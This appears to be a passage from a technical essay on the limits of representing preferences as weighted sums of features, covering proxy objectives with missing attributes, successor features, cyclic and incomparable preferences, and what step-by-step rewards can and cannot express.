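The theorem therefore doesn't explain the expedition's loss, where both goods are on the list and the value can't fall below 0. Adding √(ab) as a feature solves the expedition's problem, but a robot that ignores medicine would still leave the medicine behind, however well it combined food and fuel.

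Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, so utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four attributes can add to at most 100. The best state has 5 of each, for a total of 20. If the system maximises only revenue and engagement, it ends with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a total of 14.1.

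Here the true value function is exactly linear, and the damage comes entirely from the missing features. Because the limit is curved, maximising a weighted sum of the two listed attributes doesn't lead to an extreme choice between them. The loss stops at 14.1 because negative well-being has a positive square, so it would also use up the limit. The unlimited losses in the theorem require that lowering an ignored attribute always frees more resources for the others.

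The paper also considers two remedies. If the robot can keep every ignored attribute at its current level, a suitable proxy rises only when utility does. This is hard to arrange when nobody has listed those attributes. Alternatively, the person can change the proxy at regular intervals to cover the attributes that currently add the most utility per unit of the constraint. Each step then increases utility if the robot doesn't change the world too quickly and some further conditions hold, including that it doesn't waste resources.

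Updating the weights frequently can also make up for a missing interaction. From (6, 4), the expedition's program could move one unit from food to fuel and then learn new weights. At (5, 5) the weights would be equal, and it could stop at the best division. If it moved three units before learning new weights, it would reach (3, 7), which is worth 4.58, less than the division it started with.

### Adding up transformed objectives

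Some researchers deliberately replace a plain sum with a sum of transformed objectives. In *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values*, Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas argue that an AI system shouldn't simply add up rewards for different human values, because this skips the non-linear utility of each one. They also want to avoid a model so flexible that it needs impractical amounts of data. Their compromise is

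U = f₁(c₁x₁) + f₂(c₂x₂) + … + fₙ(cₙxₙ)

Here xᵢ is how well an action does on objective i, cᵢ is a scaling factor and fᵢ is a curve. The most successful curve tested, SFELLA, is ln(x + 1) for gains and 1 − e⁻ˣ for losses. A gain of 3 adds 1.4 to the total, while a loss of 3 subtracts 19.1, so a large gain on one objective can't easily make up for a large loss on another.

A utility U that sums transformed objectives, such as √a + √b, is still linear in those transformed objectives. It can represent diminishing returns and a strong dislike of losses, but the effect of one objective on U never depends on the level of another.

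Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021), in *Improving performance in multi-objective decision-making in Bottles environments with soft maximin approaches*, tested several curves in four small grid games. Each game has a performance objective, such as delivering bottles, and an "alignment" objective, such as not leaving broken ones behind. In Sokoban, an agent can reach its goal quickly by pushing a box into a corner, but it can't get the box out again. They compared the curves with a plain sum and with an existing method that puts alignment first until the alignment score reaches a set threshold.

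Each agent practised for 5,000 rounds, and the researchers repeated every experiment 100 times. They also multiplied the feedback for one objective or the other by 0.01, 0.1, 10 and 100, which makes nine versions of each game, including the original. After training, the best of the new curves and the threshold method did about equally well. The differences appeared in the average score during training:

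| Game | SFELLA, original | Plain sum, original | Threshold, original | SFELLA, best of nine | Plain sum, best of nine | Threshold, best of nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakable bottles | 6.54 | 1.48 | 1.81 | 6.54 | 6.05 | 1.96 |
| Unbreakable bottles | 27.99 | 28.76 | 27.09 | 28.74 | 28.77 | 28.79 |
| Doors | 4.38 | −0.47 | 3.87 | 8.29 | 5.75 | 4.09 |
| Sokoban | −10.29 | −14.97 | 10.76 | 10.92 | 10.86 | 10.88 |

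With its best weights, the plain sum came close to SFELLA in every game except Doors, though it looks poor in three of the original games. Multiplying the feedback for alignment by 100 is the same as giving alignment a weight 100 times as large. Choosing the best of nine results makes every method look better, so these figures show what each can achieve rather than what a designer should expect.

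SFELLA's main advantage was that its score depended less on the scale of the performance objective. With breakable bottles, its score stayed between 5.5 and 6.5 when performance feedback changed by a factor of 10,000, while the plain sum's score fell from 6.0 to 1.4. This is useful when nobody knows the right weights. But SFELLA was sensitive to the scale of the alignment objective. When alignment feedback was 100 times as large, it scored −3.5, compared with 6.1 for the plain sum.

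These experiments can't show whether transformed objectives fit human preferences better, because Smith and colleagues judged the agents by a weighted sum of alignment and performance. One unit of alignment counted as much as 10 to 50 units of performance, depending on the game. A plain sum with those weights would have matched this score exactly.

The results also depended on where the curve was applied. In the main experiment, Smith and colleagues applied it to the agent's estimate of its expected total on each objective. When they applied it to each reward instead, SFELLA lost its advantage with breakable bottles. They attribute the change mainly to how fast the agents learn from gains and losses, but the two methods also treat risk differently. Suppose an action has an even chance of a gain of 3 or a loss of 3. The expected result is 0, which SFELLA values at 0. If it transforms the two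 outcomes before averaging them, the value is about −8.9.

### Averages hide combinations

For a weighted sum, it makes no difference whether we average before or after evaluating the outcomes. With E for the average over chance events,

E[W·F(x)] = W·E[F(x)]

An agent with a linear value function only needs to predict the average of each feature. For example, if a commute is equally likely to take 20 or 40 minutes, a buyer who subtracts 0.05 points per minute can treat it as a 30-minute commute.

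*Planning with Expectation Models* (Wan, Abbas and colleagues, 2019) compares a world model that predicts only average features with one that predicts the probability of every possible outcome. It proves that if the value of a state is linear in its features, planning with the averages loses nothing, and adds that with a non-linear value function the two will generally give different results. Using only averages saves a great deal of work. With m features, there are m averages, while describing how each pair of features varies together takes m × m numbers, and describing triples takes m × m × m.

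Suppose the expedition's supplier will send either ten units of food or ten units of fuel, with equal chances. The average delivery is (5, 5). Applying the true value function to this average gives 5, and so does applying a linear function with weights of 0.5. But each possible delivery is worth 0, so the true expected value is 0. Using √a and √b as features reduces the error but doesn't remove it. With the weights from (6, 4), the expected score is 2.1, compared with 5.05 for a guaranteed delivery of five units of each.

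Adding √(ab) as a feature makes the value function linear again, and the feature's average gives the right answer. However, the world model then has to predict this average, and it can't calculate it from the averages of a and b, or even from the separate probabilities for each good. Suppose each good arrives in a quantity of either 0 or 10, with equal chances. The average of √(ab) is 0 if exactly one good arrives each time, 2.5 if they arrive independently (because both arrive a quarter of the time), and 5 if they only ever arrive together. The world model needs the joint distribution of a and b, meaning the probability of each combination, or it has to learn to predict √(ab) directly.

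Absorbing non-linear preferences into features therefore simplifies the value function but makes prediction harder. Wan and colleagues give the example of two yes/no features that each occur half the time but never together. The averages alone don't reveal this, so they suggest adding a third feature for "both". They don't consider this a serious limitation, and it isn't one when there are only two features. But with twenty features, any of the roughly one million combinations counted earlier might need its own feature, and the agent may have no way to know which ones will matter.

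The logarithms that worked for choosing a division can also fail when outcomes are uncertain. A certain delivery of (2.5, 2.5) is worth 2.5, while an even chance of (1, 1) or (5, 5) is worth 3 on average. But the sum of log a and log b is 1.83 for the certain delivery and averages 1.61 for the gamble, so the program wrongly chooses the certain delivery. Logarithms preserve the order of the outcomes but shrink the gap between good and very good ones, and the size of that gap matters in a gamble. To get both kinds of choice right, the features have to reproduce the true values, not just their order. Some attitudes to risk cause a deeper problem, since *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) proves that ordinary step-by-step rewards can't express the standard forms of risk aversion.

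Averages can mislead an agent that will have a choice later, even when the value of each action is linear. Suppose a corridor leads with equal probability to one of two rooms. A prize worth 1 is behind the left door in one room and behind the right door in the other, and the agent can see which room it is in. It will always get the prize, so the corridor is worth 1. But in the average of the two rooms, each door has half a prize, so an agent that plans from this average values the corridor at 0.5. *Planning with Expectation Models for Control* (2021) shows that in uncertain environments, planning with averages works for linear values of states but not for linear values of actions. In the corridor example, each room has a state value of 1 because the agent will choose the door with the prize, so averaging the two state values correctly gives 1.

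### Storing expected features for later use

The rule about averages also holds for sums over time, so an agent can adapt quickly when the weights change. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, consider an agent whose surroundings stay the same while its goals change. For example, an animal wants food less and water more as it gets thirsty, or a factory makes the same goods while their prices change.

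For each policy it knows, the agent stores how much of each feature it can expect in future. If it takes action a in state s and then follows policy π, these totals are

ψ(s, a) = E[φ₁ + γφ₂ + γ²φ₃ + …]

where φ₁, φ₂ and so on are the lists of features at successive steps and γ is the discount factor. Barreto and colleagues call ψ the successor features. They are the same kind of total that Abbeel and Ng used to compare policies, but the agent has one list for every state and action. If the reward is w·φ, the value of the action is w·ψ(s, a). When the weights change, the agent can calculate the new value of each old policy with one multiplication per feature, without having to try the policy again.

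The agent can also combine its old policies. In each state, it calculates the value of every action under every stored policy and takes the action with the highest value. If the stored values are exact, the new policy is at least as good as the best of the old ones. It is also close to optimal if the new weights are similar to weights the agent has already trained on.

Barreto and colleagues tested this in a simulated building with four rooms, where an agent had to collect good objects and avoid bad ones on its way to a goal. The values of the three kinds of object changed every 20,000 steps, which made 250 tasks. Agents with successor features earned more than twice as much reward on average as agents that reused old policies by another method, which in turn earned about twice as much as agents that used ordinary learning. In a second experiment, the researchers trained a robot arm to reach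 four targets, and it also got better at reaching eight others it had never trained on.

"Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning" calls the assumption of linear rewards "not restrictive" because one of the features could be the reward itself. This is true of any single reward. But successor features are useful for rewards the agent hasn't encountered yet, and the agent can evaluate these with little computation only if they are weighted sums of features whose totals it has already stored.

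Suppose the expedition has two long-term supply plans, and supplies don't keep from one day to the next. The steady plan delivers five units of food and five of fuel every day. The erratic plan delivers ten units of either food or fuel each day, with equal probability. With a discount factor of 0.9, both plans have expected totals of 50 for food and 50 for fuel, so no weights on those totals can distinguish the plans. If the value of each day is √(ab), the steady plan is worth 50 and the erratic plan is worth 0.

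The totals for √(ab) would be enough to resolve this, but the agent can't calculate them from the totals for a and b, which don't show which goods arrived on the same day. It has to learn the new totals for each stored policy, just as it would learn the value of a new reward. If it has kept detailed records of past deliveries, it may be able to learn from those instead of gathering new experience, but this is still far more work than changing a weight.

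Reinke and Alameda-Pineda (2021) point out in *Successor Feature Representations* that the guarantee for the original method weakens as the true reward gets further from the best weighted sum. The error in the reward can be multiplied by up to 2/(1 − γ), which is 200 when γ is 0.99. One of their examples is a reward that peaks at some preferred value of a feature and falls off on both sides, as it might for room temperature.

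Their solution replaces the total of each feature with a count of how often each combination of feature values will occur, with later occurrences counting for less. The agent stores 10 for the combination (5, 5) under the steady plan, and 5 each for (10, 0) and (0, 10) under the erratic plan. It can then evaluate either plan under any reward that depends on these features by multiplying the reward for each combination by its count and adding the results. With √(ab) as the reward, this gives 10 × 5 = 50 for the steady plan and 0 for the erratic one, with no further learning about either plan. In experiments, the method did better than ordinary successor features on both linear and non-linear rewards.

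When the features take discrete values, as in this example, the calculation is again a weighted sum, with one feature for each combination of values. The agent no longer has to guess which interactions will matter, but it may have to store a very large number of combinations. *Predictive representations* (2024), a review of this kind of learning, notes that giving every state its own feature has the same drawback. Most applications therefore still use a shorter list of features and a linear reward, as *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026) does in its theoretical analysis.

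## Which preferences cannot be expressed by any choice of features?

Adding √(ab) as a feature makes the expedition's value function linear, but only because every load already has a value. Other preferences can't be made linear by adding features, because no function V that scores each option separately reproduces them. Suppose a buyer prefers flat A to flat B, B to C, and C to A. Whichever flat V scores highest, the buyer prefers another one to it.

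### When a sum over the given features is enough

Before adding compound features, researchers can test whether a person's preferences fit a sum, usually one in which each feature has its own curve: V = v₁(f₁) + v₂(f₂) + … + vₙ(fₙ). Each term is a transformed feature, so the test shows whether transforming single features is enough or the preferences also require combinations.

Gérard Debreu proved the main result for three or more features in 1960. His central condition, independence, is much the same as Schwarz's separability. It requires that whatever two flats have in common doesn't affect which one the buyer prefers. If this holds for every group of features, at least three features matter to the buyer, and tiny changes don't make preferences jump, then a sum of curves, one per feature, can represent the buyer's preferences.

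With only two features, independence is too weak. It requires little more than that the buyer prefers more space at any level of daylight and more daylight at any size. Duncan Luce and John Tukey supplied a stronger condition in 1964. Suppose a buyer is indifferent between a small flat with fair light and a medium one with poor light, and also between a medium flat with good light and a large one with fair light. If value is a size score v plus a light score d, then

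v(small) + d(fair) = v(medium) + d(poor)

v(medium) + d(good) = v(large) + d(fair)

Adding the two lines and cancelling gives v(small) + d(good) = v(large) + d(poor), so the buyer must be indifferent between a small flat with good light and a large one with poor light. No pair of curves can fit the preferences of a buyer who prefers the large one, even if that buyer always likes more space and more light.

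Choices between lotteries require a stricter condition, for which Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa described a simple test in 1976. Offer someone an even chance of the best level of both features or the worst level of both. Then offer an even chance of best–worst or worst–best. Each feature is equally likely to be at its best or worst in both lotteries, so if V is a sum, the person must be indifferent:

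½V(best, best) + ½V(worst, worst) = ½V(best, worst) + ½V(worst, best)

The buyer who values flats at area times daylight, each rated from 1 to 5, fails this test. The lottery with matching levels is worth ½ × 25 + ½ × 1 = 13 on average, and the other is worth 5. The sum of logarithms ranks this buyer's flats correctly, but it would wrongly predict that the buyer is indifferent between the lotteries.

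V is a sum only if the indifference holds for every pair of levels. Testing only the extreme levels can miss an interaction that appears at intermediate ones. If the test fails, the preference can still be absorbed, because V still exists and a compound feature can represent the interaction.

### Why no features can express a cycle

Suppose someone prefers x₁ to x₂, x₂ to x₃ and so on up to xₙ, but prefers xₙ to x₁. If V = W·F, each of these preferences requires a positive difference in value. But the differences around the cycle are

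W·[F(x₁) − F(x₂)] + W·[F(x₂) − F(x₃)] + … + W·[F(xₙ) − F(x₁)] = 0

Each F(xᵢ) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the total is 0, but positive numbers can't add up to 0. A new compound feature adds one more entry to every F(xᵢ), and those entries cancel too. The proof also works for a non-linear V, with V(xᵢ) in place of W·F(xᵢ). Broome's remedy for Maurice's circular preferences avoids this contradiction only by counting "staying at home" as two different outcomes.

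The same cancellation also rules out some preferences that contain no cycle. In the Bradley–Terry model, a buyer who picks A over B and B over C with probability 0.73 each must pick A over C with probability 0.88. A buyer with the same first two probabilities who picks A over C only 60% of the time still ranks A above B and B above C, but the model can't fit all three probabilities.

### Scoring pairs instead of single options

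Features of pairs can express a cycle. A score s(x, y) then measures how strongly someone prefers x to y, and s(y, x) = −s(x, y). Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, built such a model for judging the responses of language models. In its simplest version, each response gets two numbers. If x has the numbers (p, q) and y has (p′, q′), then

s(x, y) = pq′ − qp′

If the responses are points on a circle of radius 1, each response beats those less than half a turn ahead of it. Three responses spaced evenly around the circle form a cycle, in which each beats the next with a score of 0.87, or a probability of about 0.70. If q is instead 1 for every response, the score reduces to p − p′, which is the Bradley–Terry model.

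The score is a weighted sum of products of one number from x and one from y, so it is linear in features of the pair. But a response has no value of its own, only a score relative to another response. Zhang and colleagues prove that with enough numbers per response, the model can fit any set of pairwise scores in which s(y, x) = −s(x, y), so it is as flexible as unrestricted absorption.

Zhang and colleagues tested their model on four small datasets of cyclic preferences. It predicted every comparison correctly, while Bradley–Terry models were right 50% to 63% of the time. Any value function gets at least one comparison wrong in a cycle of three, so a Bradley–Terry model could have scored at most about 67% if the test covered whole cycles.

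However, the researchers created these cycles rather than finding them in anyone's considered preferences. They started with responses that already had separate ratings for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness, and they changed which quality they compared from one pair to the next. For example, A might beat B on honesty, B beat C on helpfulness, and C beat A on honesty. Any fixed weights on the ratings would have ranked the three responses consistently.

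They also give examples meant to show cycles without a change of criteria. In one, three responses, A, B and C, describe the history of an arts centre in Mississippi. A is more accurate than B. Some evaluators prefer B to C because C describes a different institution, while others prefer C to A because C is thorough. This cycle combines different people's judgements, so it doesn't show that any one person has circular preferences. The four ratings for each response add up to 14 for A, 13 for B and 17 for C, which ranks C first, A second and B third, with no cycle.

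*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps an ordinary value for each response and adds a pairwise score to represent whatever the values can't. It relies on a theorem that any such preference score is the sum of a difference in value and a purely cyclic remainder. For a short list of options, an option's value is its average score against the whole list, including a score of 0 against itself.

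Suppose A beats B by 2, B beats C by 2, and C beats A by 0.5. The average scores are then 0.5 for A, 0 for B and −0.5 for C. These scores imply that A beats B by 0.5, B beats C by 0.5, and C loses to A by 1. The remainder is 1.5 in favour of A over B, B over C, and C over A.

No point on the circle can beat all three evenly spaced responses, because no half-circle contains all three. A model with only pairwise scores may therefore be unable to represent a response that beats everything in a cycle. Keeping the ordinary values as well solves this, because a response with a high enough value wins every comparison.

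On RewardBench 2, a test of how well reward models pick good responses, the gains were small. For a model based on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, Bradley–Terry scored 70.10%, the best purely pairwise version 70.08% and the combined version 70.95%. Huang and colleagues emphasise better results on questions with several equally correct answers, where the score rose from 73.53% to 74.51%, which is the gain one more correct item out of 102 would produce. The benchmark mostly compares good answers with bad ones, so its results are weak evidence of how common cycles are in people's tastes.

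### Cycles in groups of people

A group's majority preferences can be circular even if every member has a consistent ranking. Suppose one person ranks three responses A, B, C from best to worst, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No value function can represent these majority preferences, even though each person's ranking can be represented by one.

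*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that a reward model can represent majority preferences if and only if they contain no such cycle. It also proves that when at least three people's rankings of the responses are drawn at random, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. This result holds for a family of random models in which some rankings can be much more likely than others.

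This result is stronger evidence about whether a perfect reward model exists than about how badly an imperfect one would do. A single cycle among three nearly equal responses rules out a perfect fit, but a reward model that gets only those comparisons wrong could still be very useful. People also agree with each other much more than random rankings do, for instance that a relevant answer is better than gibberish.

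A program without a value function can choose responses by having two language models compete to produce the response that people would prefer. If responses A, B and C beat one another with equal strength in a cycle, the best strategy is to give each a third of the time. Liu and colleagues show that the best strategy mixes responses whenever no single response beats every other by majority. With three people, the probability that such a response exists falls roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the number of responses n grows.

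Recording who is choosing is a simpler fix for a group. If x includes the person as well as the response, each person's own weights can reproduce their ranking, as in the model by Barreto and colleagues. The cycle reappears only when someone has to make one choice for the whole group.

### Strict priority

Someone gives one feature strict priority over another if any improvement in the first outweighs every possible improvement in the second. For example, a buyer might always choose the flat with more bedrooms and consider daylight only to break ties. If daylight has a whole-number score from 0 to 9, a weighted sum handles this easily:

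V = 10 × bedrooms + daylight

Three bedrooms with no daylight score 30, and two bedrooms with perfect daylight score 29. The sum always ranks a home with more bedrooms higher because bedrooms come in whole numbers and daylight adds at most 9, which is less than the 10 points for one bedroom. If the daylight score had no upper limit, the buyer could replace the score d with d/(1 + d), which is always below 1, and give bedrooms a weight of 1.

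No value function can represent strict priority when both features are continuous. Debreu gave this example in 1954. Suppose the buyer gives area strict priority over daylight, and both are scaled to take any value from 0 to 1. Assume a value function V exists.

1. For each area a, a flat with full daylight is better than one with none, so there is a gap between V(a, 0) and V(a, 1).
2. Any larger flat is better than every flat of area a, so the gaps for different areas don't overlap.
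3. Every gap contains at least one fraction, so each area has a fraction of its own.
4. Mathematicians can arrange all fractions in a single list, but no list contains all the numbers between 0 and 1. There are therefore too few fractions, and V can't exist.

The proof doesn't assume that V is linear or continuous, so no compound feature can help. But this matters little in practice, because nobody measures area with unlimited precision. If the buyer measures to the nearest square centimetre, area comes in steps again and a large enough weight works.

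Uncertainty can bring the problem back even when features are whole numbers. A buyer may give strict priority to the expected number of bedrooms, which can take any value in a continuous range. The buyer then prefers a one-percentage-point increase in the chance of an extra bedroom to nine points of daylight, but with the weights above, that increase adds only 0.1 to the expected score. A larger weight on bedrooms can fix this comparison, but it will fail for a small enough change in probability.

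### Options that someone can't compare

A value function makes any option better than, worse than or exactly as good as any other. People sometimes seem to reject all three. Someone choosing between a career in law and one in music may prefer neither, and may still prefer neither after a small increase in the lawyer's salary. If the two careers had been exactly equal in value, the increase should have made law better.

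We can represent incomplete preferences with a set of weight lists instead of a single W. The person prefers x to y only if W·F(x) is greater than W·F(y) for every W in the set. Suppose a buyer's weight on commuting is fixed at −0.05 per minute, but the weight w on each square metre can be anything from 0.05 to 0.15. The value of a 60 m² flat with a 30-minute commute minus the value of a 50 m² flat with a 10-minute commute is 10w − 1. This ranges from −0.5 to 0.5, so the buyer can't compare the two flats.

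Adding 2 m² to the larger flat changes the difference to 12w − 1, which ranges from −0.4 to 0.8, so the buyer still can't compare the two. If the 60 m² flat had a 15-minute commute instead, the difference would be 10w − 0.25, which is positive for every weight in the range, so the buyer would prefer the larger flat. Value is still linear in the features for each W, but no single W describes the buyer's preferences.

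The same set of weights could represent a researcher's uncertainty about the buyer's true W, in which case further questions should shrink the set. If the buyer can't compare the flats, more questions will leave the set about the same size.

Incomparable options can lead to bad sequences of choices. A buyer with the 62 m² flat might swap it for the 50 m² one, since neither is better, and then swap that for the 60 m² flat with the 30-minute commute. The buyer ends up with a flat that is 2 m² smaller than the first and otherwise the same. They can avoid this by refusing any flat worse than one they have already given up, but whether they accept a swap then depends on their past choices.

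### When value depends on what happened before

Suppose a parent has one treat to give each day and wants two children, Ann and Bob, to take turns. If x records only who gets today's treat, "Ann gets it" is good on some days and bad on others, so no V(x) can express this preference, whatever features it uses. If x also records who got yesterday's treat, V needs only one compound feature, which equals 1 when today's child is different from yesterday's.

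Reward machines work in a similar way. They are small programs that move between a fixed number of internal states as events occur, and the reward for an action depends on the current state as well as the action. A machine for the parent needs only two states, "Ann had the last treat" and "Bob had the last treat". A fixed number of states isn't enough if the parent wants the children's total numbers of treats to be equal, because one child's lead could grow without limit and the machine would eventually run out of states to record it.

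Putting the complete history into x works for every value function over histories. But no complete history occurs twice, so this method has the same drawback as one feature per situation.

Some preferences concern the probabilities of outcomes. Suppose there will only ever be one treat, and the parent is indifferent between giving it to Ann and giving it to Bob but would rather toss a coin. If both outcomes have the same value, the coin toss has that expected value too, so no V over the two outcomes can favour it. The parent can express this preference by including the toss in x, so that "Ann gets the treat after a fair toss" has a higher value than "Ann gets the treat because I picked her".

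Subramani, Williams and colleagues describe a harder case in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*. Someone wants a particular history to occur with probability at least one half, but doesn't care how far above one half it is. To favour that history, a value function over histories has to give it more value than the others. The average value then keeps rising as the probability rises from one half to 1, so the function expresses a preference for higher probabilities that the person doesn't have.

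### What step-by-step rewards can't express

In reinforcement learning, the reward is usually scalar and Markovian, meaning that it is a single number that depends only on the current state and action. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate say that such a reward expresses a task if it ranks all the agent's possible policies correctly. It is much easier to just make the right policy optimal, but an agent in a complex world rarely finds the best policy, so the reward also needs to rank the imperfect ones.

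They first consider an agent with several rewards, such as one for food and one for fuel, and ask when a single reward can replace them. Their theorem says that this is possible only if the single reward can be a weighted sum of the originals. Linearity is therefore a conclusion here, not an assumption. The theorem rules out several natural ways of combining expected totals, apart from trivial cases:

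- strict priority, where the second total only breaks ties in the first
- ranking policies by their lowest total
- counting how many totals reach a set threshold
- maximising one total once another has reached a threshold

No choice of features can express a ranking of policies by their lowest total. Each day the expedition's agent collects one unit of food or one unit of fuel, so with a discount factor of 0.9, each policy's food and fuel totals add up to 10. "Always food" gives (10, 0), "always fuel" gives (0, 10), and choosing at random each day gives (5, 5) on average. The first two policies tie with a lowest total of 0, and the random one ranks first with 5. A single reward function can make the first two tie only if it assigns food and fuel the same reward, but then all three policies tie.

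Skalse and Abate base their result about risk aversion on a second theorem. If the discount factor is at least 0.5 and two rewards rank every possible history in the same order, then one reward's totals equal the other's multiplied by a positive constant, plus another constant. A designer therefore can't replace the total with its square root or logarithm to make an agent prefer a guaranteed total of 5 to an even chance of 11 or 0.

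Including history in the state can fix this too. Skalse and Abate note an exception for tree-shaped environments, where the agent can reach each state by only one route, so the state determines the past. More generally, if a game has a fixed number of steps and no discounting, the designer can add the running total to the state and reward each change in its square root. If the total goes from 0 to 4 to 9, the agent receives 2 and then 1, which adds up to 3, the square root of 9. Skalse and Abate object that a reward designed around one tree would not work in a different environment.

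The last kind of task concerns what an agent could do, not just what it does, such as "you should always be able to return to the start state". In any one environment, some ordinary reward ranks policies the same way this instruction does, but no single ordinary reward does so in every environment, because a state the agent can return from in one may be a dead end in another.

This limitation is easier to absorb into features than the problem with cycles. A feature equal to 1 when the agent can get back to the start, and 0 otherwise, makes the value function linear. An agent with a map could compute this feature, much as Fern's agent could count the steps to its goal. Skalse and Abate don't consider this satisfactory, because a designer without such a map would have to list the safe states by hand. Their theorem therefore covers features that depend only on the state and action, and doesn't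 rule out features that also depend on the surroundings.

Subramani and colleagues compare ordinary rewards with 16 other ways to specify an agent's objective. They find none that is both among the most expressive and easy to optimise with current methods. One alternative gives a whole history a score of 1 if a logical statement about it is true, such as "the agent eventually reaches the exit", and 0 if it is false. This captures goals that ordinary rewards can't, but it can't rank three fixed plans from best to worst in a world without chance, because each plan can score only 0 or 1.

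One of their proofs closely resembles using V as its own feature. They show that any value function over histories can be written as a function of a single discounted total of rewards. Suppose there are nine kinds of step, with rewards from 0 to 8, and the discount factor is 0.1. A history that starts with steps whose rewards are 3, 7 and 2 has a total that starts 3.72, so the total records every step in order. The function recovers the history from the total and looks up its value. A single reward is enough, but the preferences are specified entirely by the function applied to the total.

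### Real preferences or mistakes?

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that if someone's preferences between lotteries satisfy four axioms, the person acts as if maximising the average of some value function. Each pattern above breaks at least one of them. Cycles break transitivity, incomparable options break completeness, strict priority between expected amounts breaks continuity, and the parent's coin toss breaks independence, unless x includes the toss. Subramani and colleagues ask whether an objective that violates the axioms can be reasonable. The answer seems to depend on the pattern.

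The case against cyclic preferences is the strongest. A buyer who prefers flat A to flat B, B to C, and C to A might own C and pay £10 to swap it for B, another £10 to swap B for A, and another £10 to swap A for C. The buyer then owns C again and has £30 less.

Many cycles may also come from habits that people would give up on reflection. Suppose a buyer picks the larger flat when two commutes differ by less than ten minutes, and the shorter commute otherwise. The buyer is choosing among flats of 60, 55 and 50 m² with commutes of 30, 22 and 14 minutes. The buyer prefers the first to the second and the second to the third, because the commutes in each pair differ by only eight minutes, but prefers the third to the first, because those commutes differ by 16 minutes. Most people who noticed this would probably say they had been wrong to ignore the two eight-minute differences.

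Some apparent cycles are only noise. If someone finds three flats almost equally good and picks at random from each pair, two of the eight possible sets of answers form a cycle, so a cycle will appear a quarter of the time. Researchers need to offer the same choices repeatedly before they can conclude that a person has circular preferences. Zhang and colleagues and Huang and colleagues both cite the psychologist Amos Tversky's 1969 work on intransitive choices as evidence that people have such preferences. Their cyclic datasets can't add to that evidence, because they constructed the cycles themselves.

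There is a better case for treating the other patterns as real preferences. A parent who prefers a coin toss because it gives the children an equal chance can still endorse that reason on reflection. A majority cycle can arise without anyone making a mistake. Limits such as "never go where you can't come back from" are sensible instructions for a robot whose designers can't foresee everything it will meet. Skalse and Abate point out that an agent trained to avoid risky states as well as harmful ones may cope better when its training simulation was inaccurate.

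Strict priority is harder to judge. Most people would not spend a fortune to reduce a tiny risk by a trillionth, even though people often say that safety comes before cost. Someone who refuses every ordinary trade between the two may put a very large weight on safety. We can distinguish a large weight from strict priority only by offering extreme trades, and we have least reason to trust people's answers to those.
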